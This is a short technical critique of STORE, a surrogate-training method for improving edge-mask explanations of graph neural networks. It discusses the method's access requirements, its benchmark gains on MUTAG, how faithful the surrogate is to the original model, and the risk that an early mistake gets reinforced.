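RelEx's soft mask gives edges fractional weights, but its surrogate never trains on such edges. Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called STORE. It uses an existing explainer to select a large set of important edges in each training graph, then gives those edges high random weights and the others low ones. It trains a surrogate on both the weighted and the original graphs. The explainer runs again on the new surrogate and keeps fewer edges, for up to three rounds.

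Someone with only query access to a GNN couldn't use STORE as published, although Chen and colleagues describe the GNN as a black box. The method's first round learns a mask on the original model by gradient descent, and training the surrogates requires graphs with known labels.

It improved agreement with known patterns in most tests. The AUC of PGExplainer, which trains a network to produce masks, rose from 0.533 to 0.774 on MUTAG. GNNExplainer's gains were much smaller, and its score fell slightly on one of five datasets.

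It's less clear that the improved explanations describe the original model. On MUTAG, the surrogate and the model gave the same prediction for 80.3% of molecules. For the rest, STORE explains a prediction that the model didn't make. Chen and colleagues prove that the surrogate and the model share an explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and the task has a single correct explanation. A task with redundant evidence has more than one correct explanation, so the proof doesn't cover it, and a model's reasons are also hardest to guess from this kind of task.

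The training can also reinforce an early mistake. If the first explainer picks the wrong edges, the surrogate learns to give the right label when those edges have high weights, so the next explainer may pick them again. A version of STORE for RelEx could replace the known labels with the model's own predictions and start from RelEx's first mask, but it would face the same risk unless it checked the selected edges on the model before each round.
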